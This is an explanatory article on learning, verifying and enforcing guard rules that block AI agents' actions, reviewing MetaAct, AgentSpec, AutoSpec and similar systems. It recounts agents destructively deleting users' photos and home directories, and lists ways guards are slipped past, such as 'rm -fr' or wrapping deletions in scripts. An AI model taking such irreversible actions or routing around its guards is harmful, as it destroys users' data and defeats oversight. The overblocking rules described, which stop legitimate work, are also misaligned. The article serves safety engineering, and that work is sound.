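# Checking an AI agent's learned rules before they are enforced: automated verification and human review

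## From a learned lesson to a rule that blocks actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. It reads a description of the current situation, proposes an action such as a shell command or a click on a web page, receives the result and proposes the next action. The software around the model usually records the observations, actions and results of each run in order, and this record is called a trace.

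Agents tend to repeat mistakes because a language model does not change between runs unless someone retrains it. Researchers have therefore built agents that write down lessons from failed runs and read them before later tasks. Some newer systems turn these lessons into rules, which are programs that stop the agent from taking certain actions. A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong written lesson, because it may block correct work every time the same situation comes up, or lead people to trust a protection that does not work. A learned rule therefore needs checking, by automated tests or by people, before it takes effect.

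### A deleted folder

File deletion is a simple example. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop. The agent's script ran `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and everything inside it, on a folder that the agent took to be separate and empty but that held fifteen years of family photographs. The photographs were not in the computer's trash, and Davidov recovered them only because Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier iCloud backup. More capable models have made similar errors. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that deleted a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

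Suppose an agent of this kind looks back over its trace and finds that it deleted a folder without first listing the contents, and that the user then complained. A reasonable lesson would be "Before deleting a folder, list its contents, and delete it only if it is empty." This lesson is a candidate rule, meaning a rule drawn from experience that nobody has yet accepted for enforcement.

This deletion rule would have saved the photographs, but it would also interfere with a lot of ordinary work. Programmers often delete non-empty folders, such as folders of compiled files that a build tool can recreate in a minute.

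### Soft guidance and hard constraints

A developer can give the deletion rule to the agent as text, in the prompt or in a file that the model reads at the start of each session. This is soft guidance, which the model may not follow. Alternatively, the developer can make the rule a hard constraint. A program outside the model, called a guard, then checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks the rule.

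Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both soft guidance and hard constraints. Users write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes, based on the user's corrections. Anthropic's documentation describes these instructions and notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and directs anyone who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides to use a hook instead. A lesson that Claude Code learns by itself therefore starts as soft guidance, and turning it into a hard constraint takes a separate step.

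A hook is a small program that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in its work. Anthropic's guide to hooks explains how a hook can block shell commands. When the model proposes a command, Claude Code first passes it to the hook. If the hook ends with exit code 2, Claude Code cancels the command and shows the model the hook's error message so that the model can try something else. If the hook ends with exit code 0, the command goes on to the normal permission process. The guide includes a sample hook that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`.

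### Meta-Policy Reflexion

*Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines learned text rules and a hard check in one agent. It builds on Reflexion, an earlier method in which an agent that fails a task writes an analysis of the failure and tries again. The analyses help with that task, but the agent then discards them. Wu and colleagues wanted to keep the lessons and reuse them on other tasks without retraining the model.

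After a failed run, a language model reads the trace, looks for the point where the run went wrong, and writes corrective rules in a "predicate-like" form. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in a given situation. In this form, the deletion rule might read `delete(folder) requires listed(folder) and empty(folder)`.

The system then adds the new rules to a store, the Meta-Policy Memory. Wu and colleagues write this step as

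M ← M ∪ f(τ)

where M is the memory, τ is the failed trace and f is the reflection that produces the rules. As written, the step only adds. It contains no test of a new rule and no way to remove a bad one. The paper's introduction mentions confidence weights on the rules, but the method section defines none, and confidence weighting appears again in the list of future work.

On later tasks the system retrieves the rules that bear on the current situation and places them in the prompt. The model chooses its action from the situation and the rules together:

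aₜ = π(sₜ, Mₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, Mₜ is the set of retrieved rules, π is the unchanged model and aₜ is the action it proposes. At this stage the rules only guide the model, so it can still propose an action that a rule forbids.

After the model proposes an action, the hard check, which the paper calls an admissibility check, tests whether the action is in C(sₜ), the set of actions that the constraints allow in that situation. The action runs if it is in the set. Otherwise, the system either asks the model again with adjusted memory or context, or runs a safe fallback action. For the deletion rule, a fallback could be to leave the folder alone and ask the user.

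The source of the constraints is less clear. In the method section, the environment or user-specified rules define the set C(sₜ). The introduction refers to actions that violate "stored constraints", which suggests that the set also includes learned rules. In the printed algorithm, however, the check receives only the action and the current situation, not the memory. It is therefore unclear from the paper to what extent the system enforced the rules it had learned. The check may have done little more than filter out commands that the environment would have rejected anyway.

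Wu and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-32b on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. On 60 training tasks, the agent succeeded 83.9% of the time after one round of learning and 100% from the third round on. They then stopped updating the memory and ran the agent on 74 held-out tasks. The agent succeeded on 87.8% of them with the rules as prompt text alone and 91.4% with the admissibility check added. The Reflexion baseline reached 86.9% after six rounds of reflection on the test tasks themselves.

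The check adds 3.6 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 74 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 74 gives 91.4%, so the figures are probably averages over the three trials mentioned in the introduction. If so, the check made a net difference in 8 of 222 attempts. The results table doesn't show the spread between trials, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many actions the check rejected or how many of those would have been correct. They do note that the perfect training score suggests the tasks share a common structure, and that the learned rules may be redundant or inconsistent and need systematic verification.

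For high-stakes use, the paper recommends tightening the thresholds of the admissibility check, having people validate the rules that become hard constraints, and investing in automated verification for high-impact rules, whose errors would be harmful or hard to reverse. These recommendations are sensible, but Wu and colleagues don't test them.

The advice on thresholds is also hard to apply because the paper defines no numerical threshold. An action is either in the allowed set or outside it. "Tightening" could mean making the guard stricter so that it blocks more actions, including doubtful ones, which would stop more correct work. It could also mean raising the acceptance threshold, so that a candidate rule needs stronger evidence before it is enforced. Fewer rules would then be in force, and the agent would have more freedom.

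### Why make a rule hard at all

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests the easy response to these risks, which is to leave every lesson as text. In its system, a language model fills in a fixed rule template, and a compiler turns the completed template into a guard. One rule, from a text simulation of school science experiments called ScienceWorld, requires the agent to direct its "focus" action at the thermometer before directing it at the object under test. The wrong order can end the episode at once, with no chance to correct the error.

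Zhao and colleagues gave the agents the same evidence from past failures, the same test tasks, the same model and the same limit on actions. The agents differed only in whether they received the additional lesson as text or as a guard. The text stated the correct rule. On ScienceWorld, agents committed at least one violation in 70% of episodes, both without the added rule and with it in their prompt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% without the rule and 39% with it as text. Guards reduced the figures to 0% on ScienceWorld and 1% on WebShop, and task scores rose in both environments.

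The near-zero figures need careful reading because Zhao and colleagues used the same learned guard to block actions and, afterwards, to count violations in the traces. A guard will find few violations of its own rule in runs where it was blocking them. The count also covers only the family of rules under comparison. Checking the guarded runs against the full ScienceWorld rule set found 78 violations, all of them repeated "look around" commands that broke a rule common to every condition. The 0% therefore shows that the guard enforced its rule, but it is not evidence that the rule was right. The 70% under text is more informative, because a correct instruction in the prompt made no measurable difference there.

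Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the agent would comply if the instruction appeared closer to the decision. When a guard rejected an action, the system inserted the exact rule into the next prompt and allowed two retries. The agent complied within those retries in 60 of 171 cases (35%) on ScienceWorld and 52 of 59 (88%) on WebShop. A timely reminder helps in some settings, but it would be a weak safeguard against irreversible actions.

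Rules given as text in the prompt worked better in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which built 19 new tasks, with 29 points to check, from corrections that users had given to coding agents in real sessions. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of the applicable preferences with no rules and 55.0% with the full list of rules in the prompt. Selecting only the rules relevant to each task made no real difference (54.0%). Compliance rose to 70.1% when the system also checked the agent's behaviour against explicit criteria during the run. That is still well below what MetaAct's guards achieved, and the kind of checking probably explains part of the gap. In the full TellOnce system, a language model judges the rules that need interpretation, and some checks can only trigger a request for the agent to revise its work. The system limits the number of these requests and records any remaining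 violations.

How well a written instruction works also depends on the model and the wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one instruction to the context files of 86 coding tasks, telling the agent to place a marker comment under every Python function it added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the phrasing. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 17% to 72%, and two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every phrasing. In the three model set-ups where wording made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version ("If you add or modify…") less often than a plain command. Sonnet 5 did worst with the version that began with "Never".

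These findings raise a concern for learned rules, because a lesson from a failure is usually written as a conditional ("If you are about to delete a folder, list it first") or a prohibition ("Never delete a folder you have not listed"). The test was limited, though, because Tsuchida and colleagues used one harmless instruction with one text per style and counted a session as compliant only if every function carried the marker. An agent might well take a warning about deletion more seriously than a request for a comment.

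Evidence from real projects is similarly mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in context files with 6,541 commits that agents made across 268 code repositories. Overall, agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

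Compliance of 70% or 80% may be good enough for a formatting preference, since a reviewer can fix the rest, but it is clearly too low for the deletion rule. The case for a hard constraint is therefore strongest when an action is irreversible and a program can tell from the available information whether the action breaks the rule.

### False blocks and missed violations

A guard can make a mistake by stopping a correct action (a false block) or by letting through a harmful or invalid one (a missed violation).

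In the guide's example, the model tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, and Anthropic's sample guard denies it. If the folder holds only temporary build files, the deletion was harmless and probably useful, so the denial is a false block. The learned deletion rule would also block this command, because the build folder is not empty. The folder would then be a counterexample to the rule, meaning a case where the rule gives the wrong result.

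The same guard also misses some violations. The command `rm -fr` does the same thing as `rm -rf` but does not contain the forbidden string. An agent may also put the delete command inside a script and run the script by name, which a guard that checks only the shell command would not detect. Davidov's agent reported that its script had run the deletion, so this gap is realistic. A fault in the guard can also let violations through. Under the default settings for most hook events, if a hook crashes with an exit code other than 0 or 2 and returns no valid output, Claude Code displays an error notice and lets the action proceed.

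Refining the rule can reduce false blocks but also make it miss violations it used to catch. Suppose a developer allows deletions inside test copies of a project, assuming the real files are elsewhere. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case where that assumption failed. A coding agent was cleaning up a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Every path it started from was inside the test copy, so a guard that checked only path names would have approved the deletions.

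False blocks and missed violations rarely do equal harm. Zhao and colleagues make this point about environments with irreversible actions, and advise interpreting each type of error according to the harm it causes. One false block on a build folder wastes a little time, while one missed violation can destroy years of work. Frequent false blocks also matter, because a guard that interrupts every build will annoy its users, who may then switch it off.

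### The order of checks

It makes sense to begin with checks that cannot do harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* shows the danger of starting with a live test. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. The agent tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as a dangerous target, and the script did. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory.

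Replay avoids this problem. It runs the guard over stored traces, without executing any commands, to see which recorded actions the guard would have blocked. MetaAct uses this kind of replay to decide which candidate rules to accept. For the deletion rule, a developer would want to see the guard block the command that destroyed the photographs and allow the routine deletions in other traces.

A replay tests the guard only on the cases in the recorded traces. If no trace contains a junction, a clean replay cannot show how the guard handles one. The next step is therefore to work out how much the available runs can show about the error rate in future work. A formal check can cover cases that were never recorded, because it is a proof or an exhaustive search over all the cases a logical model allows. However, its result depends on whether the model includes details such as junctions.

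Human reviewers check whether the rule expresses what people want. For example, they decide whether "empty" is the right condition for deletion or whether "recoverable" would be better. Before enforcing a high-impact rule, developers can also run the guard in log-only mode, where it records its verdicts on live work without blocking anything. They can then look for actions the guard would wrongly block before users are affected.

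## How candidate rules are learned, and the errors they carry

How a system produces a candidate rule affects which errors later checks have to find. In some systems, a language model writes the whole rule. In others, such as MetaAct, the model only fills in a form. A system can also start from rules written by experts and edit them as people label the agent's runs safe or unsafe.

### Letting a model write the rule

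*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small programming language for guards. Each rule names a trigger, which is the event that starts the check, then one or more predicates, and finally what happens if they are all true. The guard can stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or make the model reconsider. In this language, the deletion rule could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_delete
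trigger PythonREPL
check
  deletes_folder
  !folder_is_empty
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

This guard checks every Python program the agent is about to run and, if the program would delete a non-empty folder, asks the user for confirmation. The rule is short because the difficult part is in its predicates, each of which is a Python function. The guard therefore depends on how well the code behind `deletes_folder` recognises a deletion.

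Most of the tests in the paper used hand-written rules, but in one experiment Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to write both the rules and the predicate functions. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. For coding agents and simulated household robots, it also included a tenth of the dangerous scenarios, and the researchers tested the rules on the rest. They had only eight scenarios for self-driving cars, so the prompt included none of those.

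People still told the model what to prevent. For the robots, the researchers drew up ten safety guidelines from the dataset, such as keeping objects that cannot be heated off stove burners. The experiment therefore measures how well a model turns a known danger into a working rule. It does not test the harder task of identifying what went wrong from a trace.

The 25 rules for coding agents stopped 87.26% of the risky code. Every test case was risky, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The six driving rules kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios.

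The robot result is harder to interpret. The paper reports that the ten rules blocked 95.56% of the risky cases, but it calls this figure "precision" and gives a separate "recall" of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked cases that were risky, and recall the share of risky cases that were blocked. The rules missed either about 4% or about 29% of the risky cases, depending on which figure is the true recall.

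Some of the rules were too narrow. A rule meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files and folders in o1's examples and missed similar ones in the same system directory. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the rule matched its examples too closely. A driving rule was also too narrow, although o1 had seen no driving scenarios. It was supposed to keep the car below 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied the limit only in the fast lane.

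Other rules were too rigid. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Another rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the hand-written version adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. The sudden stop still counted as a success because the car was tested only on whether it broke the law.

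*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), a newer system, comes closer to learning from an agent's own failures. It uses one set of rules to detect harm after each step and another to prevent it from happening again. For example, if a coding agent copies the system file `/etc/passwd` into an unprotected working folder, a detection rule flags the problem, the agent deletes the copy, and the task ends. The model then writes a rule that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into user folders. Both sets of rules are in ordinary English, and the agent's model interprets them during the run, so a rule may not always give the same verdict on the same action.

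Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write the detection rules and tested them without correcting any. The table shows the results for runs in which harm occurred. Its counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Agent | Detection rules | Harm detected | Same harm prevented later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25 | 471 of 557 (84.6%) | 507 of 557 (91.0%) |
| Household robot | 20 | 143 of 149 (96.0%) | 129 of 143 (90.2%) |
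| Web browser | 25 | 39 of 44 (88.6%) | 35 of 39 (89.7%) |

The prevention figures for the robot and browser agents leave out incidents that the detection rules missed. With those included, the system prevented a repeat of about 87% of robot incidents and 80% of browser incidents. For the coding agent, the paper reports more incidents prevented than detected and doesn't explain why.

These figures are also easier to achieve than they look, because the test checked whether a blocking rule would prevent the same incident, so a rule that fits only that incident would pass. GPT-5 did write such narrow rules, including a detection rule that covered putting a metal fork in a microwave but would miss other dangerous objects. Conversely, a condition such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard" was so abstract that it would also match safe uses. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to validate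 and correct model-written rules.

They report no false-alarm rate for these rules. They found no false alarms in 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but that test used detection rules that people had written.

A further experiment tested the blocking rules over three rounds of tasks. Harmful incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 in 100 coding tasks, and from 67 to 5 and then to 2 in 100 robot tasks. The agents repeated the same risky tasks in each round, so the fall does not show how the rules would handle new tasks or how much safe work they would block.

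There is some evidence that false blocking can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentSpec with model-written rules on their own benchmarks, the agent completed 33.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 79.9% for a simple agent with no guard. On WebShop it completed none of the 100 tasks, while the simple agent completed 18%. Heavy false blocking would explain these results, but Zhao and colleagues did not analyse the causes, and they were testing a competitor to their own system.

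### Letting a model fill in a form

MetaAct, Zhao and colleagues' system, gives the model much less freedom. The model must choose from six types of rule, which the researchers based on failures they saw during development.

| Rule type | What the guard does |
|---|---|
| `ordered_once` | Requires one kind of action before another, such as focusing on the thermometer before the test object |
| `no_op_repeat` | Blocks an immediate repeat of an action if nothing has changed |
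| `idempotence_block` | Blocks an option that has already had its effect, including switching back and forth between two options |
| `revisit_block` | Stops the agent from returning to a place it has visited since a chosen action |
| `generic_deref` | Replaces a vague reference, such as "the substance", with the object that the task implies |
| `relevance_filter` | Limits a kind of action to objects that the task description mentions |

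After choosing a rule type, the model fills in the rest of the form. It can pick from a fixed set of functions that read values from the task description, such as the name of the object under test. The compiler rejects any form that combines a rule type with an unsuitable function. This prevents broken code, but the model can still choose the wrong type or value.

The form also limits what a rule can express. For the deletion rule, `ordered_once` could require the agent to list a folder before deleting one. None of the six types can test whether the folder is empty, so the rule would omit the more useful half of the lesson.

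To write a rule for one type of task, the model reads failed and successful traces of that task. The successful traces matter because agents take many of the same actions in successful and failed runs. In an early WebShop experiment, Zhao and colleagues supplied only failed traces, and the resulting candidate rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful traces.

This figure comes from a single candidate. In a later test on ScienceWorld, leaving out the successful traces did not cause harmful blocking, probably because the system still replayed every candidate before accepting it. However, the average score fell from 50.8 to 47.6, and the agent violated rules more often. *SHE* (2026) builds a similar contrast into its stored rules. Each includes a "benign exemption", and a separate memory pairs blocked cases with allowed ones.

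MetaAct then replays the candidate guard on the recorded traces. If the guard fails this acceptance test, the model receives a list of the useful actions the guard wrongly blocked and the wasted steps it missed. The model uses these counterexamples to write another version.

Since a new version may catch different failures from the old one, the system compares the old rules, the new rules and the two sets combined. It keeps whichever has the highest score:

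J = ½ρ + ½cov − 2eff − 2ok

Here ρ is the share of wasted steps that the guard blocks, and cov (coverage) is the share of failed traces in which it blocks at least one action. The other two terms penalize false blocks. The term eff is the share of useful actions (those that change what the agent observes) that the guard blocks in successful and partly successful runs, and ok is the block rate in successful runs alone.

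False blocks count four times as much as the benefits. If the other terms stay the same, a rule that adds 10 percentage points of coverage is worth keeping only if it raises the share of useful actions blocked by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The search stops after three rounds, or earlier if a candidate passes the acceptance test and blocks at least 80% of wasted steps. One ScienceWorld task ended up with 17 rules.

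Rules that cause little trouble separately can be too restrictive together, because an action has to satisfy all of them and each added rule can only add blocks. When Zhao and colleagues combined increasing numbers of accepted rules, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% with a task's own rules to 45% with a large compatible set, and to 51% when the rules overlapped in scope. In the overlapping case, the guard blocked more than half of the agent's actions in 37% of episodes.

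The learning process is unstable even with the restricted form. Zhao and colleagues ran it three times on identical evidence, and only two of the 20 task types that appeared in all three runs received the same combination of rule types each time. The finished guards behaved more consistently, agreeing on 86.1% of actions in held-out traces. A developer should still check the particular rule that will go into use, because a good result for one run is weak evidence that the next will be good.

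MetaAct's remaining errors are mostly missed violations. Zhao and colleagues compared the learned "focus" rules with their hand-written guard for ScienceWorld. The learned rules never blocked an action that the hand-written guard allowed, but they allowed about 19% of the actions it blocked. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both guards share.

Many candidates do not work at all. Across five runs, 71% of rejections happened because the candidate blocked nothing in the failed traces, including those that had prompted it. Several rejected candidates described the agent wandering away from where it needed to be, so the researchers added a rule type for this problem, `revisit_block`, but the number of task types with an accepted rule did not increase. The amount of evidence does not explain the failures either, since working and non-working candidates both had a median of two failed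 runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in turning a diagnosis into a rule. The model may describe the failure sensibly in English but then fill in a form with entries that do not match the trace.

### Editing rules that experts have written

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert rules written for AgentSpec and revises them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In practice, Ma and colleagues expect many of these labels to come from users approving or rejecting an agent's proposed actions.

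AutoSpec's overall method is counterexample-guided synthesis. One part of the system proposes a rule, and another looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the first part proposes a new rule that handles it too. In the classic form of this method, the process ends when the rule meets a complete specification of correct behaviour for every possible input. AutoSpec has no such specification, so it checks rules against the labelled traces. A rule that passes agrees with those labels but may still be wrong about other cases.

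AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical conditions from examples, to decide how to change a rule. It gives a solver the unsafe traces that the rule missed, the safe traces that it wrongly flagged, and the predicates that are true in each. The solver searches for the simplest combination of predicates that is true of all the missed traces and none of the false alarms. It can use only the 16 to 24 predicates that developers supplied for each domain.

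The solver's answer suggests which predicates to use, and AutoSpec applies them through four kinds of edit.

| Edit | Change | Effect on the guard |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Adds a condition that must also be true | Blocks less |
| AddException | Adds a condition that must be false | Blocks less |
| Relax | Removes a condition | Blocks more |
| AddDisjunct | Adds another rule beside the first | Blocks more |

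The name "Relax" is misleading, because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more actions and makes the guard stricter. AddConjunct and AddException are the edits that let more actions through, so they need particular care when a missed violation would do serious harm.

AutoSpec scores each edited version on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. The main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

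F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 when the guard flags every unsafe trace and no safe ones. It weights false alarms and missed violations equally, which would be a poor choice for the deletion rule. When versions have the same F1, AutoSpec selects the one with higher precision, meaning that a smaller share of the traces the version flags are false alarms.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with a rule about network access and 25 traces, ten unsafe and fifteen safe. The first version flags every network call:

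r₀ = net_call

In the first iteration, AutoSpec finds that this rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads software libraries. The predicate `is_pkg_mgr` separates these scripts from the unsafe ones, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

r₁ = net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr

This raises precision to 0.75, but one unsafe script still gets through. It steals login credentials and reaches the network by starting another program, which the `net_call` predicate does not detect. In the second iteration, the solver finds two predicates that identify the script, one for reading credentials and one for contacting an outside computer. AutoSpec adds them as a separate branch:

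r₂ = (net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

The process stops here, although the rule is not perfect. If r₁ caught nine of the ten unsafe traces, a precision of 0.75 means it also flagged three safe ones, and the new branch cannot remove those false alarms.

The new branch may also miss the script it was meant to catch. In AutoSpec, a rule applies only if all its conditions are true of a single event. In the detailed version of the example, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the outside computer at another. The branch would then miss the script unless its predicates also take earlier steps into account. The paper allows for predicates that do this, but does not say whether these two do.

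Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec by using 70% of 291 traces for learning and holding out the other 30% to represent incoming tasks. On the held-out traces, the edited rules reached an F1 of 0.957 for coding agents and 0.842 for household robots. The coding rules caught 91.7% of unsafe traces and raised no false alarms. The robot rules caught 88.9%, but one in five of the traces they flagged was safe.

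These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. The incoming tasks were about 57 coding traces and 30 robot traces, so a few different verdicts would change the figures noticeably. The coding result is also probably optimistic, because safe traces from real work would trigger the security predicates more often than the ones tested, which the researchers had a language model generate with prompts designed to avoid triggering them.

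The paper's headline F1 scores are higher, at 0.980 for coding and 0.933 for robots. Ma and colleagues say these scores come from held-out traces, but the numbers in their main table do not fit that description. On the robot tasks, the original expert rules missed 35 violations and had a recall of 0.327. The 35 misses are therefore 67.3% of the unsafe traces tested, which makes 52 in total. Every other robot result in the table also implies 52. The entire robot dataset contains 52 unsafe traces, so the test seems to have included all of them. AutoSpec's headline scores are also identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the traces used to refine the rules.

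The coding results have a different inconsistency. The figures for the expert rules and the other baselines imply 38 unsafe traces, while AutoSpec's figures imply 48. The methods may not have been given the same test, which weakens the claim that AutoSpec reduced false alarms by up to 94%, from 31 under the expert rules to 2. The scores on incoming tasks are a better guide to how the rules would perform.

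Editing expert rules lets a reviewer see each change separately, and practitioners in a small study found the results easy to read. But an edit can also break something that used to work. *VEPA* (2026), a more recent system that updates rules from failures during use, tries to preserve earlier correct verdicts and avoid rules that give opposite verdicts on the same action.

### Types of error

A rule is too broad if it blocks correct work, as the ban on pouring and the deletion rule do. *ActGov* (2026) found that the amount of overblocking depends on which model writes the rules. Three models wrote rules that stopped almost all attacks, but two of them wrote stricter rules that left the agent less able to do its job. Rules moved to a different type of work still stopped every attack, but task performance fell sharply.

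A rule that is too narrow misses violations similar to the ones it was learned from. Ma and colleagues give the example of a file-deletion rule that misses deletions made with Python's `shutil.rmtree` function. Tests that repeat the original failure are unlikely to reveal this error.

A rule can also address the wrong cause. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misread the user's request, requiring it to list the folder's contents first may not help. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a bad early decision may cause no visible problem until much later in a run, and that even leading models are poor at identifying the step responsible. AutoSpec's labels make such errors harder to detect because they apply to whole traces, so a rule that flags a harmless step in an unsafe trace counts as correct.

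Some errors occur because the available rule types or predicates cannot express the right condition. Suppose a rule should depend on whether the user can recover a folder, but no predicate tests this. The learning system may instead use a condition that happens to fit the traces, such as whether the folder's name contains "build". *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the related point that guards that apply fixed logical rules give consistent verdicts, but that these verdicts can still be wrong if the guards receive incomplete facts.

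Finally, the labels may be wrong. A user might approve a dangerous deletion out of habit, or reject a safe one because the command looks alarming. The system may also treat a technical failure as a safety problem. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the model to distinguish safety interventions from ordinary failures such as timeouts. It also tells the model not to assume that a guard was right just because it blocked something.

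Zhao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect MetaAct's acceptance test. With 30% label noise in the replay evidence, the share of candidates that passed fell from 64% to 41%, and the share of accepted rules that proved harmful rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. They kept the candidates fixed, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model also learns its rules from bad labels. In that case, replaying a rule on the same traces would not expose the mistake, because the rule and the test would both rely on the wrong label.

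## Testing a rule on recorded runs

A developer can test a guard on stored traces without waiting for the agent to encounter a dangerous situation again. To replay a trace, the developer goes through the recorded actions in order, gives the guard the history up to each one, and records its verdict.

### Why replay works for guards and not for advice

Replay depends on the guard being deterministic, meaning that the same history and the same proposed action always produce the same verdict. Zhao and colleagues write a MetaAct guard as a function

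G(hₜ, a) ∈ {0, 1}

where hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, a is the proposed action, 1 means "allow" and 0 means "block". A trace contains both inputs for every step, so a program can compute the verdict without calling a language model or touching the environment. Having a model write rules for 23 ScienceWorld task types took about 487,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and produces. Replaying the rules took none.

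Written advice added to the prompt, such as "list a folder before deleting it", doesn't produce a verdict on each action. It changes what the model reads, so a developer has to run the model again to see how it would act. The old trace helps little, because one different action early in the run can change everything that follows. A developer can test English rules that a model interprets, such as those in AIR, by showing the model a recorded action and asking for a verdict, but each verdict requires a model call.

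The trace also has to contain everything the guard reads. If the software recorded the command `rm -rf photos` but not what the folder contained at the time, replay cannot show whether the deletion rule would have blocked the command. Developers therefore have to decide what to record before they know which rules they will want to test.

Replay takes little compute, so developers can also use it to see how a guard reacts to small changes in its inputs. Zhao and colleagues replayed their guards over 715 recorded actions, changing only the task description. Paraphrases, synonyms, reordered clauses and an irrelevant extra clause changed no verdicts, but a rewrite that changed the task's meaning produced 22 more blocks. Some of this stability was inevitable because guards that check only for repeated actions don't use the task description.

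### The type contract

Before replay begins, MetaAct's compiler checks whether the function in a completed form suits the rule type. The list of permitted combinations is called the type contract. If T(π) is the set of functions that rule type π can use, the compiler rejects a form with function e if

e ∉ T(π)

For example, `relevance_filter` limits an action to a set of objects, so it needs a function that returns such a set. If the model leaves a field blank, the compiler fills in a default value. During development, Zhao and colleagues saw functions that did not suit the rule type and values of the wrong kind, so they designed these checks to address both faults.

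A rule that requires the thermometer and the test object in the wrong order would still pass. The default values also carry a small risk, because a blank field may mean the model found no suitable value. The guard would then enforce a default that nobody chose.

### The replay gate

The second check, the replay gate, measures what the compiled guard g would have done in past runs of the same type of task. It uses cov, eff and ok, the quantities in MetaAct's score J. The formula for coverage is

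cov(g) = (failed traces with at least one block) / (all failed traces)

and the formula for the effective-action block rate is

eff(g) = (effective actions that g blocks) / (all effective actions)

An action is effective if it changes what the agent observes, and a failed trace counts towards eff if it scored at least σ_min. Including the better failures makes sense because some runs do a lot of useful work before going wrong. The paper gives no value for σ_min.

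The definition of ok(g) as the block rate in successful traces is ambiguous. It could mean the share of actions blocked or the share of traces with at least one block. If there are ten successful traces of 20 actions each, and a guard blocks one action in every trace, the rate is 5% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

The replay gate accepts a candidate only if it meets all three acceptance thresholds:

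cov(g) ≥ 0.3 and eff(g) ≤ 0.15 and ok(g) ≤ 0.10

The coverage threshold removes rules that do little or nothing, and the other two limit false blocks. Zhao and colleagues chose the values once and did not tune them on the test tasks.

eff(g) excludes actions that change nothing because several MetaAct rules exist to stop them. A stuck agent may repeatedly try to open a door that is already open, and blocking the repeats is the right response. Suppose the traces contain 200 effective actions and 100 that changed nothing, and a guard blocks 12 of the effective actions and 60 of the others. Counting all 300 actions would give a block rate of 24%, and the gate would reject the guard even though most of the actions it blocked changed nothing. Counting only the effective actions gives 6%.

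The exclusion also prevents the opposite mistake. A guard that blocked 36 effective actions and none of the others would pass if the rate were calculated over all 300 actions, because the rate would be 12%. Over the effective actions alone, its rate is 18%, which is too high.

This definition suits text simulations, where most successful actions change the description the agent sees. It needs more care for an agent working in a terminal, because a successful `rm` command normally prints nothing. A developer who judged effects by printed output alone might class every successful deletion as having changed nothing. The gate would then fail to count the false blocks that the deletion rule is likely to cause. Comparing the files before and after each command would avoid this.

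### A worked example

Suppose a developer replays the deletion rule on ten failed runs and a set of successful ones. MetaAct's form cannot express that a folder is empty, but the arithmetic is the same for any deterministic guard. The table shows the results if the guard blocks 12 or 36 of 200 effective actions.

| Quantity | Threshold | 12 effective actions blocked | 36 effective actions blocked |
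|---|---|---|---|
| cov | At least 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| eff | At most 0.15 | 12/200 = 0.06 | 36/200 = 0.18 |
| ok | At most 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Verdict | | Accept | Reject |

The extra 24 blocks could come from runs that rebuilt a project many times, deleted the old build folder each time, and then failed for some other reason. They would raise eff but not ok, which is computed only from successful runs. The guard could block up to 30 of the 200 effective actions and still pass.

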